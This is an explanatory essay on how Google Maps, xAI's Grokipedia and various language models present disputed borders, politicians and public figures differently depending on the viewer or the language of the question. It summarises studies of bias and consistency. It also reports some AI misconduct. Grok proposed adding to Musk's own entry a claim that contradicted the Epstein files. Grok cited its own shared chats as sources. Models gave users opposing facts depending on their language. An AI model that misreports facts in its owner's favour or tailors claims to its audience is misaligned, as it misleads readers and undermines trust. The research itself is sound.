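Google does the same with borders. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Google Maps showed people in Russia a solid international border between the peninsula and the rest of Ukraine. People in Ukraine saw no such border, and people in most other countries saw a dashed line, which marks a dispute. In India, Google shows Kashmir as entirely Indian, while viewers elsewhere see dotted lines.

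Publishers of paper atlases couldn't show different versions to different readers within a single edition, so they needed a rule they could defend to everyone. A blog at Canterbury Christ Church University describes one publisher that was criticised for showing Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The publisher answered that it treated every state alike, marking whichever capital the state had named, together with the situation on the ground. Where there was room, it gave the city's Hebrew and Arabic names equal weight. Its critics could at least see the same page as its supporters and argue about the rule.

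Changing the map for each country lets a company operate in countries whose laws conflict. It is also a crude way of storing facts by viewpoint, but the company chooses which viewpoint to show based on the user's location and doesn't mention the others. Graham and Ford warned that users couldn't compare their results with other people's. The dashed line around Crimea is shown mainly to people in countries with no claim to it, while Russians and Ukrainians each see a map that shows its status as settled.

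## Grokipedia and encyclopedias written by a model

Google chooses which version of a border each person sees, but it takes most of its names and facts from other people's registers and databases. Elon Musk's company xAI went further on 27 October 2025 by launching Grokipedia, an English-language encyclopedia that its own language model, Grok, writes and revises. Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", presented Grokipedia as a less biased alternative. It had about 885,000 articles at launch and more than six million by August 2026.

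### How Grok writes and revises an article

Much of Grokipedia began as Wikipedia text, which anyone may copy and alter under Wikipedia's licence if they give credit. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". A month before the launch, Musk had said Grok would work out what on a page was true, partly true, false or missing, then rewrite the page (Fortune, 2025).

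xAI has not disclosed the process in any detail. *LLMpedia* (2026) points to signs that Grok writes from documents it looks up. Some published articles contained leftover text from the model's exchanges with its search tools, and others merged different people, such as a politician and a basketball player. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, has two entries. One of them credits him with 19 years in minor league baseball, which belong to another Bill Adair, who died in 2002.

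Readers can't edit articles directly, but they can highlight a passage, click "Suggest Edit" and fill in a form (Robert Hart, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*). Grok then either rejects the suggestion or approves it and makes the change. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026).

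Grok also submits suggestions to itself. By February 2026 these made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), and Grok accepted about two-thirds of them, compared with 70% of the suggestions from people. In one case it proposed adding to congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as a "minor interpersonal conflict". A Wikipedia editor might well have done the same. In another, it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. The batch released the day before had mentioned him several times, though a mention is not evidence of wrongdoing.

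### Who decides at each step

| Step | English Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first version | Volunteers | Grok, often starting from a Wikipedia article |
| Changing the text | Anyone, except on restricted pages | Grok; readers can only make suggestions |
| Ruling on a disputed change | Other editors, on a public discussion page | Grok |
| Judging sources | Editors, in public debates | Grok, by a process xAI has not disclosed |
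| Keeping a record | Every version, with the account that saved it | A log of suggestions and their outcomes |

When Grokipedia launched, readers couldn't see what edits had been made, as PolitiFact pointed out in November 2025. xAI later added an edit log, but it is unreliable. Somebody at xAI, or its software, seems to have rewritten most of the encyclopedia on 14 March 2026. Each suggested edit was tied to a highlighted passage, and when the system could no longer find that passage, it relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of the ten launch-week edits that Grok approved for the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

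The reviews then stopped almost entirely. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions and found almost no decisions after 25 April. About 13,000 suggestions were still waiting in August, including several pointing out that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. They had to compare archived copies of about 480 pages to find out whether Grok was still changing articles without logging it, and none of those pages had changed. xAI made no announcement. Updates resumed in late September, and version 0.3 came out on the 30th.

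The Wikimedia Foundation could in principle switch off editing on Wikipedia too, but the almost one million people who edit the site each year would notice within minutes.

### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly everything on the site in its first days, with their Wikipedia counterparts. They split each article into short overlapping passages and used software to score how similar in meaning the two encyclopedias' passages were, with 1 as a perfect match. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's content, but did this study independently.

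A notice on 56% of the articles stated that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Those with the notice scored 0.90 on average, and the rest 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also partly copied, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok rewrote articles on disputed subjects more heavily than others. Of 2,056 articles in Wikipedia's category of controversial topics, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all Grokipedia articles. The controversial articles had an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.73, against 0.82 for other articles. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grok had mostly adapted those on sport, biology and technology, but had replaced far more of those on politics, history, religion and people. It had also replaced more of the articles that Wikipedians rate highest. The articles it was most likely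 to replace were therefore often the ones editors had spent the most time arguing over or improving.

Grok rewrote a far larger share of its articles than Ruwiki's editors did. The launch figures are somewhat out of date. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, examined 1,394 pairs of articles and found the second version of Grokipedia much less wordy than the first.

### The sources Grok cites

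Wikipedia and Grokipedia share 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. But Wikipedia's top 100 has 40 mainstream news outlets and two academic sites, while Grokipedia's has 29 mainstream news outlets and 19 academic sites. Grokipedia also cites social media and other user-written sites more often.

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias' citations against Wikipedia's Perennial Sources list. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Generally unreliable sources made up 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times out of tens of millions of citations, while Wikipedia cited neither.

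Using Wikipedia's list to grade its rival is a bit circular, since Musk's complaint is that Wikipedia's editors misjudge sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings. Sources scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Someone who distrusts Wikipedia's editors may also distrust those experts, but the result doesn't depend on a single list.

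The gap is most striking on controversial topics. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes Mantzarlis's finding that 85% of Grokipedia's articles on these topics cite at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because Grokipedia has about twice as many citations overall, and an article with more citations is more likely to include an unreliable one.

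Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's citations include 1,050 links to conversations that people had with Grok and then shared on X, Musk's social network. A sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt's handling of a food contamination scandal cites a conversation that begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of the material was "speculative", but the article omitted the warning.

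### Mike DeWine and other politicians

In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law called the "Heartbeat Bill", which banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that he signed it and what it prohibited, but Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". DeWine's supporters and opponents could agree that he has long opposed abortion, but "pro-life" is the name his side uses for itself. Wikipedia's sentence also uses a term favored by the law's supporters, "fetal heartbeat", where a more clinical account would use "cardiac activity".

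Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, tested whether this sentence was typical. They ran the biographies of American politicians through software that estimates how likely it is that the author of a sentence supports conservatives, and how likely that the author supports liberals. From this they calculated:

lean = average probability "supports conservatives" − average probability "supports liberals"

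shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

DeWine's biography had a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126 to the right. That was also the average shift for the biographies of the 572 Republicans in the February 2026 sample, 89% of which moved right. The biographies of the 590 Democrats hardly moved on average, and 53% of them shifted right.

Koch and Posztos then compared the shifts with how 1,022 politicians had voted in Congress, using a standard score that is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. In November 2026 the relationship was roughly:

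shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 would move right by 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 would move left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideology but doesn't favour a party. The first conclusion seems right, but there is also a tilt to the right, because someone exactly in the middle would move right by 0.067 and only politicians more liberal than about −0.3 would move left.

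The software can't distinguish between an author taking a side and one just describing a politician's positions. Longer articles might describe more of these positions, though the pattern also held where the two articles were similar in length.

Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia described Republicans more favourably if Musk's political committee had spent money on their races, but they compared only 27 such Republicans with 31 others. Individual entries seem closer to Musk's own opinions. For example, Grokipedia's article on the British politician Keir Starmer emphasised criticism of his record on child sexual exploitation cases as chief prosecutor, which Musk has also criticised. NBC News reported in November 2025 that Grokipedia's article on Musk omitted the gesture he made at Donald Trump's inauguration, which many people saw as a Nazi salute. Wikipedia's article on him included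 it.

### Whose judgment to trust

Musk considers Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". He has a point about its sources, since other researchers have measured a lean towards outlets with liberal audiences. If Wikipedia's editors have excluded good sources, a second encyclopedia that judges sources differently could give readers a comparison. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie summarise earlier research which found that both encyclopedias mostly use left-leaning framing, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia, which would put it slightly closer to the centre.

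Adair thinks Grokipedia can add balance and context that Wikipedia lacks. Wikipedia's article about him is 700 words long and has no errors, but it also has no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's entry on him as a journalist, however, is 5,600 words long and contains 32 errors, or about one every 175 words. He counted seven of these as details that Grok had invented.

Larry Sanger, who might be expected to support Musk's project, reviewed his own *Grokipedia* entry soon after the launch. He traced several mistakes to bad sources and complained that Grok lacked the judgment to question a source that others contradicted.

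The critics object mainly to who makes the decisions. McGrady (2025) argues in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* that Grokipedia is less a successor to Wikipedia than a return to an older model of central control. A 2026 analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which DiResta and Robertson quote, argues that Wikipedia's openness makes bias "visible and contestable", while automated authorship hides it inside the model.

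The critics have the stronger argument, though Musk may be right that Wikipedia's editors are biased. Someone who thinks those editors were wrong to reject the Anti-Defamation League as a source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict can read their whole discussion and reopen it. If Grok leaves a source out, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the model rated it unreliable, never found it, or followed an instruction, so readers can't challenge the decision.

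### When other AI systems cite Grokipedia

Grokipedia also reaches people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson report that the marketing software company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers by March 2026, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. The Verge reported in January that Google's and Microsoft's chatbots mostly drew on Grokipedia for niche or obscure questions. That limits how many people see it, but those questions also have the fewest other sources to check it against.

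DiResta remarked on a Lawfare podcast that this amounts to one AI deciding that another AI's website is reputable. It also makes sources look more independent than they are. Suppose a chatbot looks up the invented Northern Front and finds three pages that call it a terrorist organisation: a Wikipedia article, Grokipedia's adaptation of it, and a blog post written with Grok's help. The chatbot might report that three sources agree, even though only Wikipedia's editors made that judgment and the other two pages repeated it.

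Grokipedia's citations wouldn't show the connection to Wikipedia. Although more than half of its articles carried the notice crediting Wikipedia, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that only 445 of its citations, about one in 100,000, were to Wikipedia or its sister sites. If Wikipedia's editors later corrected their article, Grokipedia might keep the old version, as it would have during the five months when its articles didn't change.

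Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source, partly to avoid this kind of circle.

### Wikipedia's ban on model-written text

In March 2026 English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. The stated reason is that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026). For example, models sometimes invent facts that no reliable source supports.

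The policy makes two exceptions. Editors may use a model for light copyediting, such as fixing typos, if a person reviews the result and the model adds no new information. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition if they are fluent in both languages. The policy warns that models can change a text's meaning in either case. Fluency helps an editor catch such changes, but a faithful translation of a slanted article keeps the slant. A perfect translation of the old Croatian account of Jasenovac, for example, would have brought its distortions into English.

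The ban will be hard to enforce because some people write like chatbots. The policy therefore requires evidence beyond style before anyone is punished, and editors should check whether the text follows content rules and look at the person's other recent edits. Repeat offenders can lose the right to edit, though they can appeal. Some model-written text will surely get through, but a named account is still responsible for it, and other editors can remove it.

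Wikipedians were still debating how to use AI in November 2026. Adair suggests they use it for what Grok did well, which was finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Under the new rule, an editor could probably have a model search for overlooked sources, then read them and write the sentence herself.

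## How model answers on disputed territories change with the language of the question

In tests published in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 picked Russia as Crimea's owner when the question was in Russian, and Ukraine when it was in Ukrainian. This is more surprising than disagreement between Wikipedia's language editions, which have different authors, because a chatbot uses the same model in every language.

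### The same question in 49 languages

That result comes from BorderLines, the dataset of 251 disputed territories. Li and colleagues took the disputes from a list on English Wikipedia as it stood in May 2023, keeping only current disputes over land between two or more countries. For each dispute, they wrote a multiple-choice question, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", and translated it into the main language of every claimant. Including the English versions, the dataset has 726 questions in 49 languages.

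Li and colleagues had software translate the question once per language, with placeholders for the names, and then inserted separately translated names. This kept the rest of the wording constant within each language, whereas translating every question separately could have produced "land" in one question and "region" in the next. The resulting questions may be ungrammatical in heavily inflected languages.

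Wikipedia's list names a single controller, the country that runs the place, for 161 of the territories. Li and colleagues use this country as the reference answer, and treat the controller of the other 90 as unknown. Their three measures all rest on a "concurrence score" (CS), which compares two countries:

CS(a, b) = 100 if a and b are the same country, otherwise 0

- Agreement with the reference answer is the CS of the listed controller and the model's English answer.
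- Consistency is the average CS over all pairs of the model's answers about a territory, whichever countries they name. For n answers c₁ to cₙ, it is Σ CS(cᵢ, cⱼ) / n(n − 1), where i and j differ.
- The language gap is (Con − Non) / Non. Con is the CS of the listed controller and the answer in the controller's language. Non is the average of the same comparison for the other claimants' languages.

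Suppose Ostria controls the invented Corvan Islands, which Velland and English-speaking Northmark also claim. A model answers "Ostria" in Ostrian and English, but "Velland" in Vellish. Its English answer names the controller, so agreement is 100. Only one of the three pairs of answers matches, so consistency is 33.3. Con, the score in the controller's language, is 100. Non, the average score in the other claimants' languages, is 50, because the model scores 100 in English and 0 in Vellish. The gap is (100 − 50) / 50 = 1, or 100%.

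If the model had answered "Velland" in all three languages, its consistency would be 100 and its agreement 0. Calculating the gap for this one territory would then require dividing by zero. The published gaps avoid this because they use Con and Non averaged over all territories with a known controller.

### What GPT-4 and older models answered

The smallest model Li and colleagues tested, a version of BLOOM with 560 million parameters, had a gap of 115%. GPT-4 named the controller 76.9% of the time in the controller's language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages, a gap of 21.6%. Its consistency was 70.8. A small gap can also come from poor accuracy, because a model that guesses at random has no gap. One version of Google's mT5 had a gap of 2.2%, but it matched the reference answer only 52.5% of the time, not far above the 43.5% expected from guessing.

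Li and colleagues also changed the instructions they gave GPT-4 before each question:

| Instruction | Agreement | Consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 79.5 | 70.8 | 21.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 80.1 | 72.3 | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.1 | 63.7 | 33.8% |
| Reason from the majority language and religion | 70.8 | 76.3 | 21.5% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the gap, but where the list named no single controller, consistency fell from 65.6 to 56.3. The instruction also failed on the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most of the world considers Syrian. GPT-4 chose Syria in Arabic and Israel in Hebrew, despite the instruction to follow the internationally recognised status. When it had to reason from language and religion, it said in Hebrew that most people in the Golan were Jewish and spoke Hebrew, and in Arabic that most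 were Muslim and spoke Arabic. The population is split roughly evenly between Israelis and Arabs, so each description fitted only the half that supported GPT-4's answer.

The scores leave out anything a model adds after naming a country. Asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 answered "Russia" and added that the international community did not recognise the annexation. Asked in Ukrainian, it answered "Ukraine" and added that Russia had annexed the peninsula in 2014. BorderLines counts these answers as complete disagreement, but a reader of either full reply would learn much the same facts.

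### Adding passages from Wikipedia

In their retrieval follow-up, Li and colleagues varied the languages of the Wikipedia paragraphs they gave the models. Mixing languages nearly closed GPT-4o-mini's gap. When all the paragraphs were in the language of the question, the gap narrowed in the four larger of the seven models, even though a Russian speaker would then get only Russian articles. In the full-size version of Cohere's Command-R, it fell from 28.7% to 12.2%, and to 5.9% with mixed languages. The gap widened in the three smallest models when the paragraphs matched the question's language, rising from 3.5% to 45.8% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Command-R.

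Consistency did not always improve along with the gap. Same-language paragraphs lowered consistency from 79.9 to 77.2 for GPT-4o and from 78.6 to 71.7 for GPT-4o-mini. Command-R's consistency rose from 64.2 to 74.3 with same-language paragraphs and to 78.7 with mixed ones. The gap can improve while consistency falls because the gap measures only a systematic tilt towards the controller in its own language, whereas any difference between answers lowers consistency.

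Li and colleagues also mismatched the languages, for example by pairing a Spanish question about Ceuta with Arabic paragraphs. The gap for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 then reversed to −9.0%, meaning that it named the controller less often when asked in the controller's own language than in the others. This suggests that the Wikipedia editions favour different claimants and that the model followed whichever edition it was given.

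A model's answer can change with the language of the question even when the source text stays the same. GPT-4o received the same neutral English paragraph about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, with questions in several languages. In Vietnamese, it chose Vietnam and described Vietnam's claims as well established. In Chinese, it chose the People's Republic of China and cited China's administration of the islands from Hainan.

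*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tests a remedy in which the model argues through the retrieved passages before it answers. Compared with ordinary retrieval, this raised GPT-4o's scores on two measures of consistency for BorderLines questions by 15% and 19.6%. Both measures also required the answer to match the listed controller.

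### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Newer models still vary with language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on ten pairs of statements about the war. One statement in each pair takes Russia's side and the other Ukraine's. For instance, one bases a legitimate claim to Crimea on Russia's historical ties, and its counterpart bases one on Ukraine's recognised borders. Each model scored its agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores. For each language, Chupilkin calculated:

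balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance can range from −100 (entirely on Ukraine's side) to 100 (entirely on Russia's). It was negative in every language: −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Answers in Russian therefore took Ukraine's side less strongly than answers in Ukrainian, whereas GPT-4 had given opposite answers on Crimea in the two languages. The models had different tasks in the two tests, so this doesn't prove that models have improved.

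Chupilkin then matched languages to the countries where they are official. Answers tended to lean more towards Russia in the languages of countries whose people viewed Russia more favourably (correlation 0.57 across 35 countries) and whose governments gave Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). The correlation with UN votes was weaker, at 0.38.

Poor comprehension of some languages may explain part of this pattern. The balance closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic in which models have probably seen little text. A model with poor comprehension of a language may give statements middling scores, which would move the balance towards zero and make the language look more pro-Russian. Chupilkin's use of automatic translations could make this worse. But poor comprehension can't explain the results for Russian or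 Mandarin, which have a great deal of text online.

Chupilkin suspects that wartime propaganda has entered the training data, but did not trace it. Bladon and Bent, cited in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), instead attribute geopolitical bias to post-training and say that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

### Telling a position from a habit of agreeing

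Some models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. If such a model agrees that China's claims in the South China Sea rest more on legitimate rights than on unlawful expansion, it looks pro-Chinese. But it might also agree with the reverse, that they rest more on unlawful expansion. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by putting every claim to the models in both directions, a technique borrowed from opinion surveys.

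They convert each answer to a score from −2, strongly pro-China, to +2, strongly pro-US. If S₁ is the score for the original claim and S₂ the score for its reverse, then:

net bias = (S₁ + S₂) / 2

swing = |S₁ − S₂| / 2

A model that agrees with both versions of the South China Sea claim scores −1 on the first and +1 on the second, for a net bias of 0 and a swing of 1. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores −1 both times, for a net bias of −1 and no swing. Averaging the two scores cancels the effect of a tendency to agree and leaves any real position.

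Guey and colleagues asked 11 models about seven topics in English and Mandarin, repeating each version of a question 64 times and collecting 19,712 responses. Mistral Small agreed with statements more readily than any other model, but its net bias was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus had a clear pro-China net bias of −0.73. The method can't detect a model that agrees only with certain kinds of claims, and it scores both a refusal and a balanced answer as 0.

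All 11 models leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. The average shift in Portuguese, the comparison language, was only 0.12, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin. On the South China Sea, xAI's Grok 4.3 fell from 0.20 in English to −1.79 in Mandarin, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1.27 to 0.05, with lower scores leaning more towards China. DeepSeek V4 Flash hardly changed, but it already scored −1.73 in English.

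On Taiwan, by contrast, the American models shifted little, and Claude and Grok became slightly more pro-American in Mandarin. But the question was whether a US commitment to defend Taiwan would make the area more stable, which a model could answer either way without taking a position on whose territory Taiwan is.

The developer's home country mattered about as much as the language. The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones 0.12. The test included only one model from most developers, so it can't separate the effect of the country from other differences between the companies.

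### Taiwan and Kashmir

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten direct questions about Taiwan's status, in both English and Chinese. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. Twelve models had different scores in the two languages. Ko's figure of 15 also includes three models that scored the same in both but not perfectly. With so few questions, only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant. It passed five questions in Chinese and one in English.

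Ko suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have tuned its English answers to spread Beijing's view abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Ko's result conflicts with Guey and colleagues' finding that Chinese models lean further towards China in Mandarin. The script may explain the difference, because Ko wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, while Guey and colleagues used the simplified characters of the mainland. DeepSeek may have been adapting to a question that looked Taiwanese. GPT-4's answers also varied with the script in BorderLines. When answering as a UN peacekeeper, it assigned Taiwan to the People's Republic in simplified characters and to the Republic of China in traditional ones.

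Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, which side was justified in various disputes. On seven disputes between countries with different languages, the models' position reversed with the language of the question in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish. Some of these reversals probably weren't caused by the change of language, since rewording a question within one language could also reverse the answer. Eight models sided with India over Kashmir in English, but seven of those eight gave the opposite answer to at least one of three paraphrases.

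### Wikipedia as the answer key

In their retrieval study, Li and colleagues use "factuality" to mean agreement with the controller listed on Wikipedia. The term fits poorly because BorderLines asks whose territory a place is, not who runs it, and a model that answers according to international recognition can lose points. Other answer keys make the opposite choice. While checking questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li found that Wikidata lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine, whereas a key based on control would list Russia. Wikidata also lists Loaita Cay, one of the Spratlys, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines claim it too.

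Wikipedia's list also changes. Li and colleagues compared the May 2023 version with one from August 2021 and found that 21 of the 181 territories in both had a different entry for the controller. In every case, one version named a country and the other did not. Wikipedia editors gave citations and reasons for these changes, but the changes could still raise or lower a model's score when its answers stayed the same.

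The retrieval study also takes its questions, reference answers and documents from Wikipedia, so when a model's "factuality" rises after it is given those documents, this partly means that its answers match Wikipedia more closely. Giving a model documents does not always make it more likely to name the country in control. On Crimea, which Russia controls, GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia without documents and Ukraine with them.

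Li and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper that these disputes have no ground truth, so they avoid the word "accuracy". Of their three measures, only consistency does not depend on the reference answer, since the gap also counts how often a model names the listed controller. Ko's answer key is more openly one-sided. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passes a reply only if it acknowledges the sovereignty of the Republic of China. A researcher in Beijing could score the same replies by the opposite standard and reverse the ranking.

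Another kind of test compares a model's answers with each other, so researchers don't have to decide first who owns a territory such as Crimea. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote legal scenarios in which one country attacks or abuses another, then swapped the two countries' names. An even-handed model should give the same analysis both times. They tested seven models on 5,600 such pairs and had another model rate the differences between the two replies from 0 to 15. For all seven, the replies differed more when the countries were in conflict or tension than when they were invented or were pairs such as France and Germany, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. This test doesn't vary the language of the question, but the same method could work in any language.

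### Whether every language should get the same answer

In the BorderLines paper, Li and colleagues accept that a model might adapt to its users' cultural norms, but they object to it giving different users different facts, because this deepens divisions between the two sides of a dispute. In their retrieval paper, they take no position on which outcome is desirable.

Consistency across languages is too weak a goal by itself. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten of Ko's questions in both languages, so its results were consistent. A developer can also make answers more consistent by giving the model the same English sources for every user. In five of the seven models in the retrieval study, English paragraphs alone produced the most consistent answers of any retrieval setting, but those answers would also carry over any blind spots in English Wikipedia.

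The language of a question is a poor guide to what the user believes. Many Ukrainians, for example, speak Russian at home. If a model adapts its answers to the language, a Russian speaker in Kharkiv may get answers less sympathetic to Ukraine than those given to a Ukrainian-speaking neighbour living under the same bombardment.

A better goal would be for answers in every language to contain the same basic facts about who controls a place, who claims it and who recognises those claims. GPT-4's two replies on Crimea came close to this, despite naming different owners. Researchers would have to test for this by checking whole answers instead of a single choice of country. Names and emphasis could still vary. An Arabic answer about Ceuta might call the city Sebta and spend longer on Morocco's case, as long as Arabic and Spanish speakers both learned that Spain governs it and Morocco claims it.

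## How models judge disputed people and organisations

A researcher can check whether an answer about Ceuta includes who governs the city and who else claims it. An answer about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked secret files on American surveillance in 2013, is harder to check. Two descriptions could give the same dates and charges, yet one could leave readers thinking he is a hero and the other that he is a traitor. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, measured how favourably 19 models described 3,991 people.

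### Describing a person, then scoring the description

Many earlier tests gave models political questionnaires. The answers often change with the wording or the order of the options, and few people use a chatbot that way. Buyl and colleagues instead used two steps:

1. They asked each model to "Tell me about Edward Snowden", with no hint that they were interested in its attitude.
2. They opened a new conversation and gave the same model its own description, introduced as something "someone" had written. The model had to say what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

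In trials, models often refused when asked to evaluate a person morally. They refused much less when judging what looked like a stranger's text.

The people came from Pantheon, a database of famous people based on Wikipedia. All were born after 1850 and had Wikipedia articles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. In late 2024 the researchers queried each model in whichever of these languages it supported. About 257,000 of the 307,000 responses passed their checks for refusals, mistaken identity and similar problems.

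GPT-4 then gave each person ideological tags, such as support for human rights or criticism of China, based on their English Wikipedia summary. The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each tag. Some models rate everybody generously, so for comparisons between regions and languages they subtracted each tag's average across the groups, and then each group's own average. Here is an invented example:

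| | Human rights campaigners | Nationalists |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's ratings | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Group B's ratings | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Group A after both subtractions | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Group B after both subtractions | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Group A counts as the one that favours human rights campaigners, even though group B rated them higher. Models that the study reports as more negative about a type of person may still describe such people favourably. Most ratings were "positive" or "very positive", and every model in every language gave the top rating to Nicholas Winton, who rescued children from the Nazis.

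### Differences between regions and companies

Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. Chinese models were particularly unfavourable to critics of China. The language of the question had similar effects. Answers in Russian, for example, were more favourable to critics of the West.

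The researchers then compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably, while the Chinese models mostly gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive values, such as inclusivity and sustainability. xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Meta's models resembled Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's resembled Grok.

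Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with economic strategy and central planning. Compared with other Chinese models, the two also leaned in opposite directions on support for the United States and Europe versus China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu built its model for the domestic market, while Alibaba wanted to compete abroad.

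### Whether models reflect their creators

The study's title suggests a cause, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not try to identify one. At least four things could produce such differences: the developer's intentions, the text the model learned from, its post-training, and the language of the question.

The study can isolate the effect of language by comparing one model's answers in several languages, but a model may write the same description in two languages and rate it more generously in one. The study can also show differences between developers' models in a single language, as in the English-only comparison of American models. It can't separate the effects of intent, training text and post-training on the finished model. The regional averages also reflect differences in language and model size. The Russian models supported only Russian and English, and the Arab group consisted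 of two fairly small models, Jais and Silma.

The American results don't fit the title well. If models reflected their creators' ideology, the similarity of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Grok would suggest that the people who run those companies share Elon Musk's outlook. The German model Teuken fits better. Its developers wanted it to reflect European values, and in French and Spanish it was one of the most progressive models in the study. But it also answered "very negative" unusually often.

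Each model also scored its own descriptions, so a difference between models could come from the descriptions or from the scoring. Buyl and colleagues considered using a single model as the judge, but its own ideology would have affected every score. Abboud and colleagues used models to judge whether replies favoured one country over another, and combined several ratings because they considered single ones too noisy. Agreement with human annotators still depended on the judge. In cases where both named a country, Claude's combined verdicts matched the annotators' 96% of the time, compared with 79% for another model, GLM-4.7. Averaging scores across the thousands of people described reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct consistent errors in how a judge scores certain kinds of text.

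Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate pretraining from post-training. They took seven small open models from seven companies and compared each one before and after post-training. The models read invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The score for China is:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

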